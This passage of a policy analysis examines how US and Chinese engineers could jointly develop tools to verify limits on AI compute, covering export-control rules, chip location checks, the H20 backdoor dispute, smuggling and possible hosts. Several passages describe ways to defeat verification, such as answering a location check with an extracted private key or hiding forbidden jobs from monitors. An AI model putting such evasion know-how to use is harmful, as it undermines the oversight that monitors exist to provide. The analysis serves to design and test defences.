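The other main exclusion covers unpublished research and is in section 734.8 of the regulations, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The technology must arise during or result from fundamental research, and the researchers must intend to publish it. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers normally publish and share widely with their peers. They must also not have agreed to any limits meant to protect commercial secrets or national security.

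The exclusion covers a project's results, but not controlled technology that someone brings into the project. Nvidia, for example, could not use it to share an unpublished firmware design with a joint laboratory. A sponsor may review a paper before publication, but only to remove its own proprietary information or to protect patent rights, and a patent review may delay publication only temporarily. Federal laboratories may also review their own scientists' work.

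Joint testing fits these conditions badly. Suppose a team of American and Chinese researchers found a way to extract a private key from an Nvidia chip, and agreed to keep it secret for six months while Nvidia worked on a repair. Security researchers would consider that responsible, but it is a restriction on publication, so the work could lose its exclusion until the six months were over. The Americans might then need a licence to keep discussing the attack with their Chinese colleagues.

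Restrictions on staff cause a similar problem. According to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's guidance, *fundamental research exclusion exemption*, a project loses the fundamental research exclusion if it accepts limits on team members' citizenship. Two governments that sent only approved nationals to a laboratory would probably be imposing such limits.

US export controls exclude some work on technical standards. After BIS listed Huawei, American companies stopped sharing information in standards bodies where listed companies were present, even when the work was legitimate. BIS tried a temporary licence in 2019 and new rules in 2020 and 2022. It decided that the companies' withdrawal harmed American security more than sharing low-level technology would, according to the Federal Register (2024). In July 2024 it stopped regulating releases of low-level technology and some cryptography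 for standards work, provided the participants intend to publish the standard.

For the forms of joint work distinguished earlier, the rules come out roughly as follows, although BIS would have to classify the particular device.

| Form of work | Likely position under American rules |
|---|---|
| Exchanging published results | Free |
| Parallel development | Free if both sides publish what they exchange |
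| Agreeing a specification | Free if it counts as standards work, uses only low-level technology and ends in a published standard |
| Testing a tap or power meter together | Often free with an unlisted civilian partner; unpublished details need a licence if the partner is on the Entity List |
| Testing an advanced chip's security features together | Probably needs a licence, unless everything exchanged is public |
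| Building a device together | Depends on its parts and on the factory |

Testing on Chinese hardware could also break American rules. In May 2025 BIS warned that this was a risk of using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The guidance made an allowance for people who obtain a chip only to analyse what it can do. Measuring the current that one Ascend chip draws might qualify, but running a monitored cluster of them for a month probably would not.

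### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The United States wants verification features in its chips for its own reasons, chiefly to catch smugglers. The simplest feature is the location check mentioned earlier, in which a trusted server times a chip's signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time t, the chip's distance d from the server is limited by

d ≤ speed of light × t ÷ 2

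If a server in Singapore receives a signed reply within 5 milliseconds of sending a request, the reply must have come from within 750 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The operator can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but can't speed up the reply to make the chip appear nearer. However, someone who had extracted the chip's private key could answer from a laptop in Singapore while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

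In practice, network delays make the result less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Central Singapore is less than 20 miles from Johor Bahru in Malaysia, so the method can't always show which country a chip is in. It also can't show what the chip is doing or who is using it.

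Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks of this kind for exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger without legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes abroad. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a location signal or a periodic inspection. A study of stronger features would be due after two years, and Commerce could then take up to two more years to require them. If the president signed the bill in December 2026 with those deadlines intact, the first requirement might take effect in December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as the end of 2030.

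Rehman also points to a clause that would let the Commerce Department record where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. That record would help whoever verifies a later AI agreement. But it would cover only American chips abroad, so China would get no equivalent information about chips in the United States.

The bill is close to becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, but as of 4 December it had not released the final text of this one.

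Nvidia has partly changed its position. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could track the chips, though they put nothing in writing.

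On 30 November, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool, which Nvidia introduced in 2025, lets customers prove where their chips are. It relies on server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement and left it to Congress and the administration to decide which chips China may buy.

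### The H20 dispute

Beijing reacted to the idea of tracking exported chips long before Congress was ready to vote on it. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had said it expected to resume selling the H20 in China. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either capability.

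Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, also denied that they had kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in such features would help hackers.

The worry about remote shutdown is reasonable, although an openly announced location check is not a backdoor and the regulator may have had commercial motives, since a scare about the H20 helps Huawei. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he planned a stricter bill, under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect until somebody had verified it. Whoever issued those licences could withhold them. An American engineer who offered to help design a monitor for a Chinese data centre would have to explain why the monitor would never acquire a remote shutdown function.

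### Chip sales and smuggling in December 2026

American policy on chip sales to China has changed several times. As Lawfare recounts, the Trump administration banned sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again a few months later, and in December 2025 said it would also permit sales of the much more powerful H200. The H200 is one generation behind the Blackwell chips, which remain banned. One of the bills now attached to the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would prohibit Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Another, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

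China has also limited purchases. After the summons, officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 they reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. By November, new data centres with state funding reportedly had to use Chinese AI chips. Officials reportedly approved some H200 purchases early in 2026, but Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal. It still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Beijing has also denounced the three bills (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

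Smuggling fills part of the gap. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips, but that the company had complied with the rules. The committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Scott also complained of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this remote use.

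Smuggling would also hinder an AI agreement. The prover has to declare its chips, and a Chinese company that declared smuggled Blackwells would be giving American prosecutors evidence. The company would be safer leaving them out, but they would then be the kind of hidden capacity that the verifier is looking for. An agreement would therefore need an amnesty, or at least a promise not to use declarations to enforce export controls. Senators who want to block chip sales may find that hard to accept.

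### Whether the controls help or hinder verification

Supporters of export controls can argue that scarcity gives Washington leverage, because if China needs American chips, the United States can offer them in return for monitoring. Lawfare describes the recent reversals as a departure from the long-standing American position that the controls are not negotiable. That change would make such a bargain easier. But the AI Overwatch Act would rule out offering Blackwell chips for a year and a half, and a president could not promise other advanced chips if Congress might block the licences.

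They can also argue that shared knowledge of chip security would weaken the controls. Attestation under a treaty and location checks in smuggling investigations would rely on the same root of trust. A Chinese engineer who learned in a joint laboratory how to extract its key could defeat both. Huawei could also use what it learned about protecting keys to improve its own products. This is a strong argument against joint work on mechanisms inside advanced chips, but it has little bearing on work on power meters.

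The opposite argument is that the controls push China towards chips that the US can't build verification features into. Suppose 80% of a Chinese company's AI chips are American, and each year it replaces a randomly chosen quarter of its whole stock with Huawei chips. After four years the American share would be about 25%. A location check or certificate built into Nvidia's chips would then miss about three-quarters of the company's chips, and a cheater would use those for a forbidden run. Supporters of the MATCH Act would answer that Huawei can't make that many chips if its suppliers can't get the chipmaking machines. That may be true for some years, but it would be unwise to design an agreement that depends on it.

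The H20 dispute also supports the earlier warning that Beijing would distrust tools first used to enforce American restrictions. Chinese officials became suspicious of the chip because some members of Congress wanted a feature in it. Washington can still use location checks to enforce its own rules, but it should keep them separate from any shared tool it proposes to Beijing.

### Ways to work within the rules

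The broadest option is a licensed exemption. BIS could authorise named teams to exchange information about named devices, while excluding the design and manufacture of AI chips. The standards rule is a precedent, because it lets Americans share some unpublished technology even with Huawei, but BIS needed five years and several attempts to arrive at it. BIS could easily revoke an exemption it grants on its own authority, and after the H20 was banned and allowed again within months, a Chinese laboratory would have reason to doubt that this one would last. Congress could make the exemption more durable by putting it in a statute, but the current Congress is moving in the other direction. A more modest step would be to ask BIS for a written advisory opinion on a specific project before anyone travels.

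Using older chips avoids the need to export new ones. Chinese companies bought H20s legally, and American laboratories have many H100s from the same generation, so each side could run the same test at home and compare the results. However, unpublished information about a chip's design remains controlled even if the chip is old. The results would also have to be checked again on newer hardware.

Publishing the designs is the easiest option, and it suits counting rules and cryptographic proofs, where most of the work is already public. It is least suited to flaws, because disclosing one could expose data centres that rely on the flawed design. A team could avoid this problem by testing only purpose-built prototypes, which no working data centre would depend on yet, and publishing every flaw immediately.

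Engineers can build external devices without knowing how to make an AI chip, and the devices can monitor a Huawei chip as well as an Nvidia one. Some export controls can still apply. A tap for the fastest links might need a high-end programmable chip that requires a licence, and a partner on the US Entity List would complicate even a simple project. But an American tap maker and an unlisted Chinese university could probably do a good deal of testing without permission from the US government. They would also have to check China's own export control law, which dates from 2020.

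If the parties want a guarantee processor, separate chips built to one specification would cause fewer legal problems than a common chip, because only the specification would cross the border. Engineers could draft the specification in an existing standards body and publish it, which would make it more likely to qualify for the 2024 exclusion than a document two governments negotiated in private. An older Chinese factory could probably make the processor because it is simple, so no American would need to help an advanced factory.

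The best starting point is a published specification for external devices, with prototypes that each side builds at home. BIS could then license the joint attacks on those prototypes under a separate, much smaller application. Attacks carried out at a laboratory in a neutral country would still require a licence, because American export rules apply to American technology abroad.

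## Who could host the research

A joint laboratory in a neutral country would still need American licences, so a host has to offer more than neutrality. Several existing bodies could do part of the work, but none could do all of it today.

### Six tests for a host

1. Both rivals have to take part, either as governments or through institutions their governments trust.
2. Engineers need modern AI chips to test on, ideally Chinese as well as American ones.
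3. Participants need legal cover, meaning licences or exclusions that let them discuss what they find.
4. The host has to protect secrets, including flaws that nobody has repaired yet.
5. Somebody has to pay for several years of work.
6. Results need a route to the officials who would negotiate an agreement.

Money should be the easiest of these. Suppose a test site had 64 H100s at $30,000 each and 20 engineers who cost $300,000 a year each. The chips would cost about $1.9 million and the staff $6 million a year. Either government could easily afford that.

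Chips are harder. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Nvidia H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A shared site would probably be limited to the H200 too. A joint team could still start by repeating Amodo's pilot and Kimpson's power measurements, which both use H200s. But in the same week as Bessent's statement, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A site in a third country that let Chinese engineers use its chips might fall under those rules.

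The table gives my rough judgement of the main candidates as they stood in early December 2026. It covers each test separately because a single score would be hard to give.

| Candidate | Both rivals | Modern chips | Legal cover | Secrets | Money | Route to negotiators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China government dialogue | Yes | Either side could supply them | Could grant it | Possible | None announced | Direct |
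| Network of government AI institutes | No, China is outside | Through its members | For members | Some experience | Yes | American side only |
| UN scientific panel | As individual experts | No | Published work only | No | Little | Yearly report |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No, unlikely to attract the United States | Probably Chinese ones | Not for Americans | Untested | Probably from China | Chinese side only |
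| Singapore | As guests | Within American rules | Partial | Untested | Yes | Informal |
| Standards bodies | Yes | No | Good for published standards | No | Members pay their own way | Indirect |
| Track II groups | As individuals | No | Published work only | No | Donors | Informal |

### The government dialogue

During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold government talks on AI. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington did not issue a parallel statement at the time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies that would have to run the talks.

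The incident-alert system mentioned earlier began as an American proposal, which Bessent put to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls on chips were not part of the talks. Within a week the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

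Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the hour-long meeting, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. They did not settle their disputes over chips, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

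This dialogue is the only candidate that could supply licences, money and a direct route to negotiators. But it has no laboratory, and the topics announced so far do not include verifying limits on compute. Leaving out export controls keeps a bitter dispute out of the talks, but it also prevents the delegates from settling whether American engineers may discuss chips with Chinese engineers.

The Trump administration would probably also resist anything that looked like a new international authority. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) showed that the two presidents were still far apart.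 A joint test of a power meter would be easier to defend in Washington than a new agency, because it would commit neither country to a limit.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials and industry representatives. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Their proposal covers risks and incidents, but the governments could add a subgroup on verification.

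The Chinese newsletter aisafetychina quotes an expert who considers a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers technical exchanges and joint or parallel exercises. A small experiment might also appeal to politicians who want something to announce. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says both sides may want to start with something relatively easy, but he was referring to farm trade, which he contrasted with AI and chip controls.

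### Which agencies could act as counterparts

Asia Society argues that, besides mistrust, there is an institutional obstacle. In both governments, the agencies that know most about testing AI models have little authority, which rests instead with agencies that know too little about models. The two countries' first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, had this problem. The National Security Council and State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator took part in a supporting role. The channel did not survive the change of American administration, and Asia Society thinks this was mainly because generalists ran it.

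For verification research, the likely counterparts would be these.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Political sponsor | Treasury, under Bessent | Office of Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Arms control diplomacy | State Department | Foreign Ministry |
| Technical work | Energy Department laboratories; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT); China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) |
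| Export licences | Commerce Department | Commerce Ministry |
| Security review | National Security Agency | Ministry of State Security; internet regulator |

CAISI seems the obvious American choice because it has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but its political position is weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. A joint project would need more independence, because people will believe its successes only if it also publishes its failures. CAISI also belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, which might help the Americans get a licence but is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

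The Energy Department's laboratories are a better fit for this job. Their scientists have worked on nuclear verification for decades, and since April 2024 the department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks on classified systems. In the 1990s the laboratories partnered with China's weapons laboratory, which is now on the Entity List and would be a difficult choice for a project meant to need few export licences.

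CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, is more promising. In July 2026 it launched an initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models, and it has experience with technical standards. CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that is a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, could recruit people from universities and companies. But Asia Society finds that Beijing has not given any body clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. Both governments would have to name an agency with the power to approve a test, and keep that agency in place long enough to see the results.

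### Groups that have only one of the rivals

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore belong to it, but China does not. Its members have tested the same models in several languages and compared results, which is useful practice for getting two laboratories to agree on a power meter reading.

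The network could develop verification tools faster without China. But Chinese officials would then receive a finished product from a group that excluded them, and they would have the same reasons to distrust it as they would a tool made by the United States. The network would be more useful as a source of outside testers. A team from Singapore or Kenya, both founding members, could attack prototypes from both countries and might seem reasonably neutral to Beijing.

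The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, has the reverse problem. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. China could give it money, chips and political support, but a US administration that rejects global governance of AI is unlikely to join. American engineers would also have trouble persuading their government to trust a device that the organisation had tested without them.

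It could still matter later, because an agreement between the United States and China would need other countries to report the chips on their territory. Some governments may accept instructions to do this more readily from an organisation they helped to found than from Washington.

### Panels and standards committees

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Its first report puts about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. If that is right, an agreement between those two countries could cover most of this computing power.

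But the panel is badly placed to test equipment. Its members serve as individuals, it has no laboratory, and its mandate runs for three years. It also avoids recommending policies, because the co-chairs think that would politicise its evidence. It could review published tests of verification tools and explain the tools' reliability to governments that lack the expertise to judge it themselves. Its annual report feeds into a UN dialogue that is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

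Standards bodies already bring American and Chinese engineers together on detailed technical work. The main international committee on AI standards, run by ISO and IEC, has an American secretariat, and its first chairman worked for Huawei. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, has a group working on ways to benchmark AI.

Such a committee would be well suited to writing the counting rules or the specification for a network tap. It could publish the text, and American participants might qualify for the 2024 exclusion from export controls. But an ISO standard typically takes about three years, during which Nvidia might release several new chips. The committee could standardize the parts that change slowly, such as how a tap labels a record, and put the settings for each chip in a list that engineers can update more often. Someone else would still need to build the tap and try to defeat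 it.

### Singapore and the unofficial channels

Singapore has come closest to bringing the right people together. On 18 and 19 May 2026 it held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) came out of that meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 members of the steering committee work at Chinese institutions, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who had also attended the Venice meeting. Employees of Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance contributed, as did employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

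The contributors agreed on a research agenda, which they call a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". Its section on verification covers whether an AI system works as specified, not whether a state is keeping an agreement. The contributors also say that cooperation on managing AI risks is often in everybody's interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". That exception rules out cooperation on the inner workings of an Nvidia chip but not on a counting standard.

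All of them took part in a personal capacity. They include people from the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes and from CAICT, but nobody from an American government agency. The results therefore have no official route into the talks that Bessent leads. Washington could fix this with little effort by sending a few people from CAISI or an Energy Department laboratory to the next exchange.

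One drawback of housing the chips in Singapore is that American senators already suspect Chinese developers of using advanced chips there remotely. A laboratory that invited Chinese engineers to do so openly would need very clear permission. It would be simpler for Singapore to host the people who write the specification and compare the results, while the hardware stays in the two countries.

Track II groups have some of the same strengths. The Safe AI Forum, which published Shih and colleagues' argument for research that both countries would trust, can arrange a meeting when officials are not speaking. Tsinghua CISS, where Dong and Xiao work, describes such talks as a supplementary channel for think tanks, scholars and retired officers, whose work may eventually support official negotiations. Its staff want the renewed government dialogue to begin with misuse of AI by non-state actors, so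 even a sympathetic institution does not put verifying limits on states first.

These groups could draft a test plan and find out which parts each government would accept. But they could not keep an intelligence agency from learning about an unrepaired flaw, and their members, such as retired generals, can't issue export licences.

### A research institute between two blocs

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, shows that rival states can do research together at a permanent neutral host. Scientific organisations from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded it in 1972 to study problems common to industrial societies, such as energy supply and pollution. An American, Howard Raiffa, was its first director, and a Soviet official, Jermen Gvishiani, chaired its council. Austria housed the institute in a former Habsburg palace.

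The members of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis were academies and similar bodies rather than governments. This mattered in 1982, when the Reagan administration ended American support amid worries about Soviet spying. The US National Academy of Sciences left, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership with private money. Several other countries were also paying, so the institute kept going until relations improved, and it was still operating after the Soviet Union collapsed. China's national science foundation joined in 2002.

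Negotiators also used the institute's work in preparing a treaty, the 1994 protocol on sulphur emissions. In the 1980s its researchers had built a computer model, called RAINS, that estimated how sulphur from one European country fell as acid rain on others and what reducing the emissions would cost. Officials could change the assumptions and see how each country's share changed. Negotiators from Eastern and Western Europe accepted the model as a common basis for calculation.

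That is encouraging for shared rules on counting compute. American and Chinese negotiators could use a common program to see how each exception would affect the totals, much as European officials compared sulphur limits. But the institute's researchers worked on civilian problems with data they could share. They did not examine weapons, search for hidden factories or try to break devices that one side might later use to deceive the other. A host for joint attempts to break network taps would need stricter security and closer government supervision, and would give up some of the independence that helped the institute survive.

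### The researchers who already do this work

The project's host will need specialists, and most of those who meet openly do so outside government. On 17 May 2026, the day before the Singapore exchange began, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026*. The workshop ran alongside a leading computer security conference, which helped attract people who know how to break computer systems as well as people who work on AI policy.

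The programme covered most of the tools a verifier might use. Researchers discussed how to repeat a model's output on another machine, how to extend cryptographic proofs to the amount of computation used in training, and how to detect tampering from a chip's physical behaviour. Many wanted to start with proving which model is running, because it looks feasible soon and companies would pay for it. A bank, for example, may want to confirm that it is using the same model that outsiders tested. Such customers could help fund the field, although they worry mainly about careless suppliers, while a treaty verifier's main concern is a hostile state.

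The organisers offered small, quick research grants, and Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were all hiring engineers. The published account names speakers from universities such as Harvard and MIT but no Chinese institution. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes another workshop, specifically on treaties, where about 40 people spent several days planning what to build. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, initiated that workshop and also helped run the secretariat for the Singapore exchange. Inviting Chinese hardware engineers to a workshop on published designs for taps would be a small step for the same organisers.

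A treaty could eventually create a more official host for the research. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate its restrictions and verification. Both countries would also keep their own means of verification. The council could fund research and settle disputes quickly because it would have few members.

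But this technical body would exist only after the two countries had signed, and they may not sign until they have tools they trust, so the two governments need to arrange the early testing some other way. The draft also restricts research that could endanger verification. Read broadly, that would cover attempts to defeat a network tap, so the body would need an exemption for authorised attacks.

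### A permanent laboratory or a short experiment

A permanent laboratory could keep its engineers together and retest the tools whenever Nvidia or Huawei released a new chip. Staff would remember why a device failed two years earlier, and officials could ask them to explain an alarm. But over the years the staff would also learn a lot about how to evade the tools. Critics could easily single out the laboratory after any spying scandal, and it would need money from every new Congress.

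A time-limited experiment requires much less from the two governments. In 1988, the first explosion came only about three months after the agreement on joint nuclear tests, though the scientists had prepared beforehand. For AI, each country could set up one server rack on its own territory, with a power meter and network taps built to a common specification. For 90 days, a neutral team would hide forbidden jobs among the declared work, on a schedule unknown to the people watching the monitors.

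If the tools caught all 60 hidden jobs, the two sides could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 5% of similar ones, because

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Having no false alarms in the 90 days would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below one a month for each rack. But a rate of one a month would still mean about 33 false alarms a day at a site with 1,000 racks. An experiment of this size could expose a bad tool or justify a larger trial of a good one, but it could not show that a tool was ready for use in a treaty.

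It would also be out of date fairly soon. I would still start with the experiment, because a modest result in 2028 is worth more than a laboratory that the governments are still negotiating over. An 18-month project that began in the middle of 2027 could also publish its results before the next American president takes office in January 2029. That matters because the Geneva channel did not outlast one American administration.

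If the experiment went well, the governments could repeat it on newer chips. The seismologists' Group of Scientific Experts ran its three trials this way over about a decade, using stations that states already controlled. Between trials, a secretariat of perhaps five people in Singapore could maintain the specification, keep the published records and organise the next test. If one government withdrew, whoever restarted the work would still have those records.
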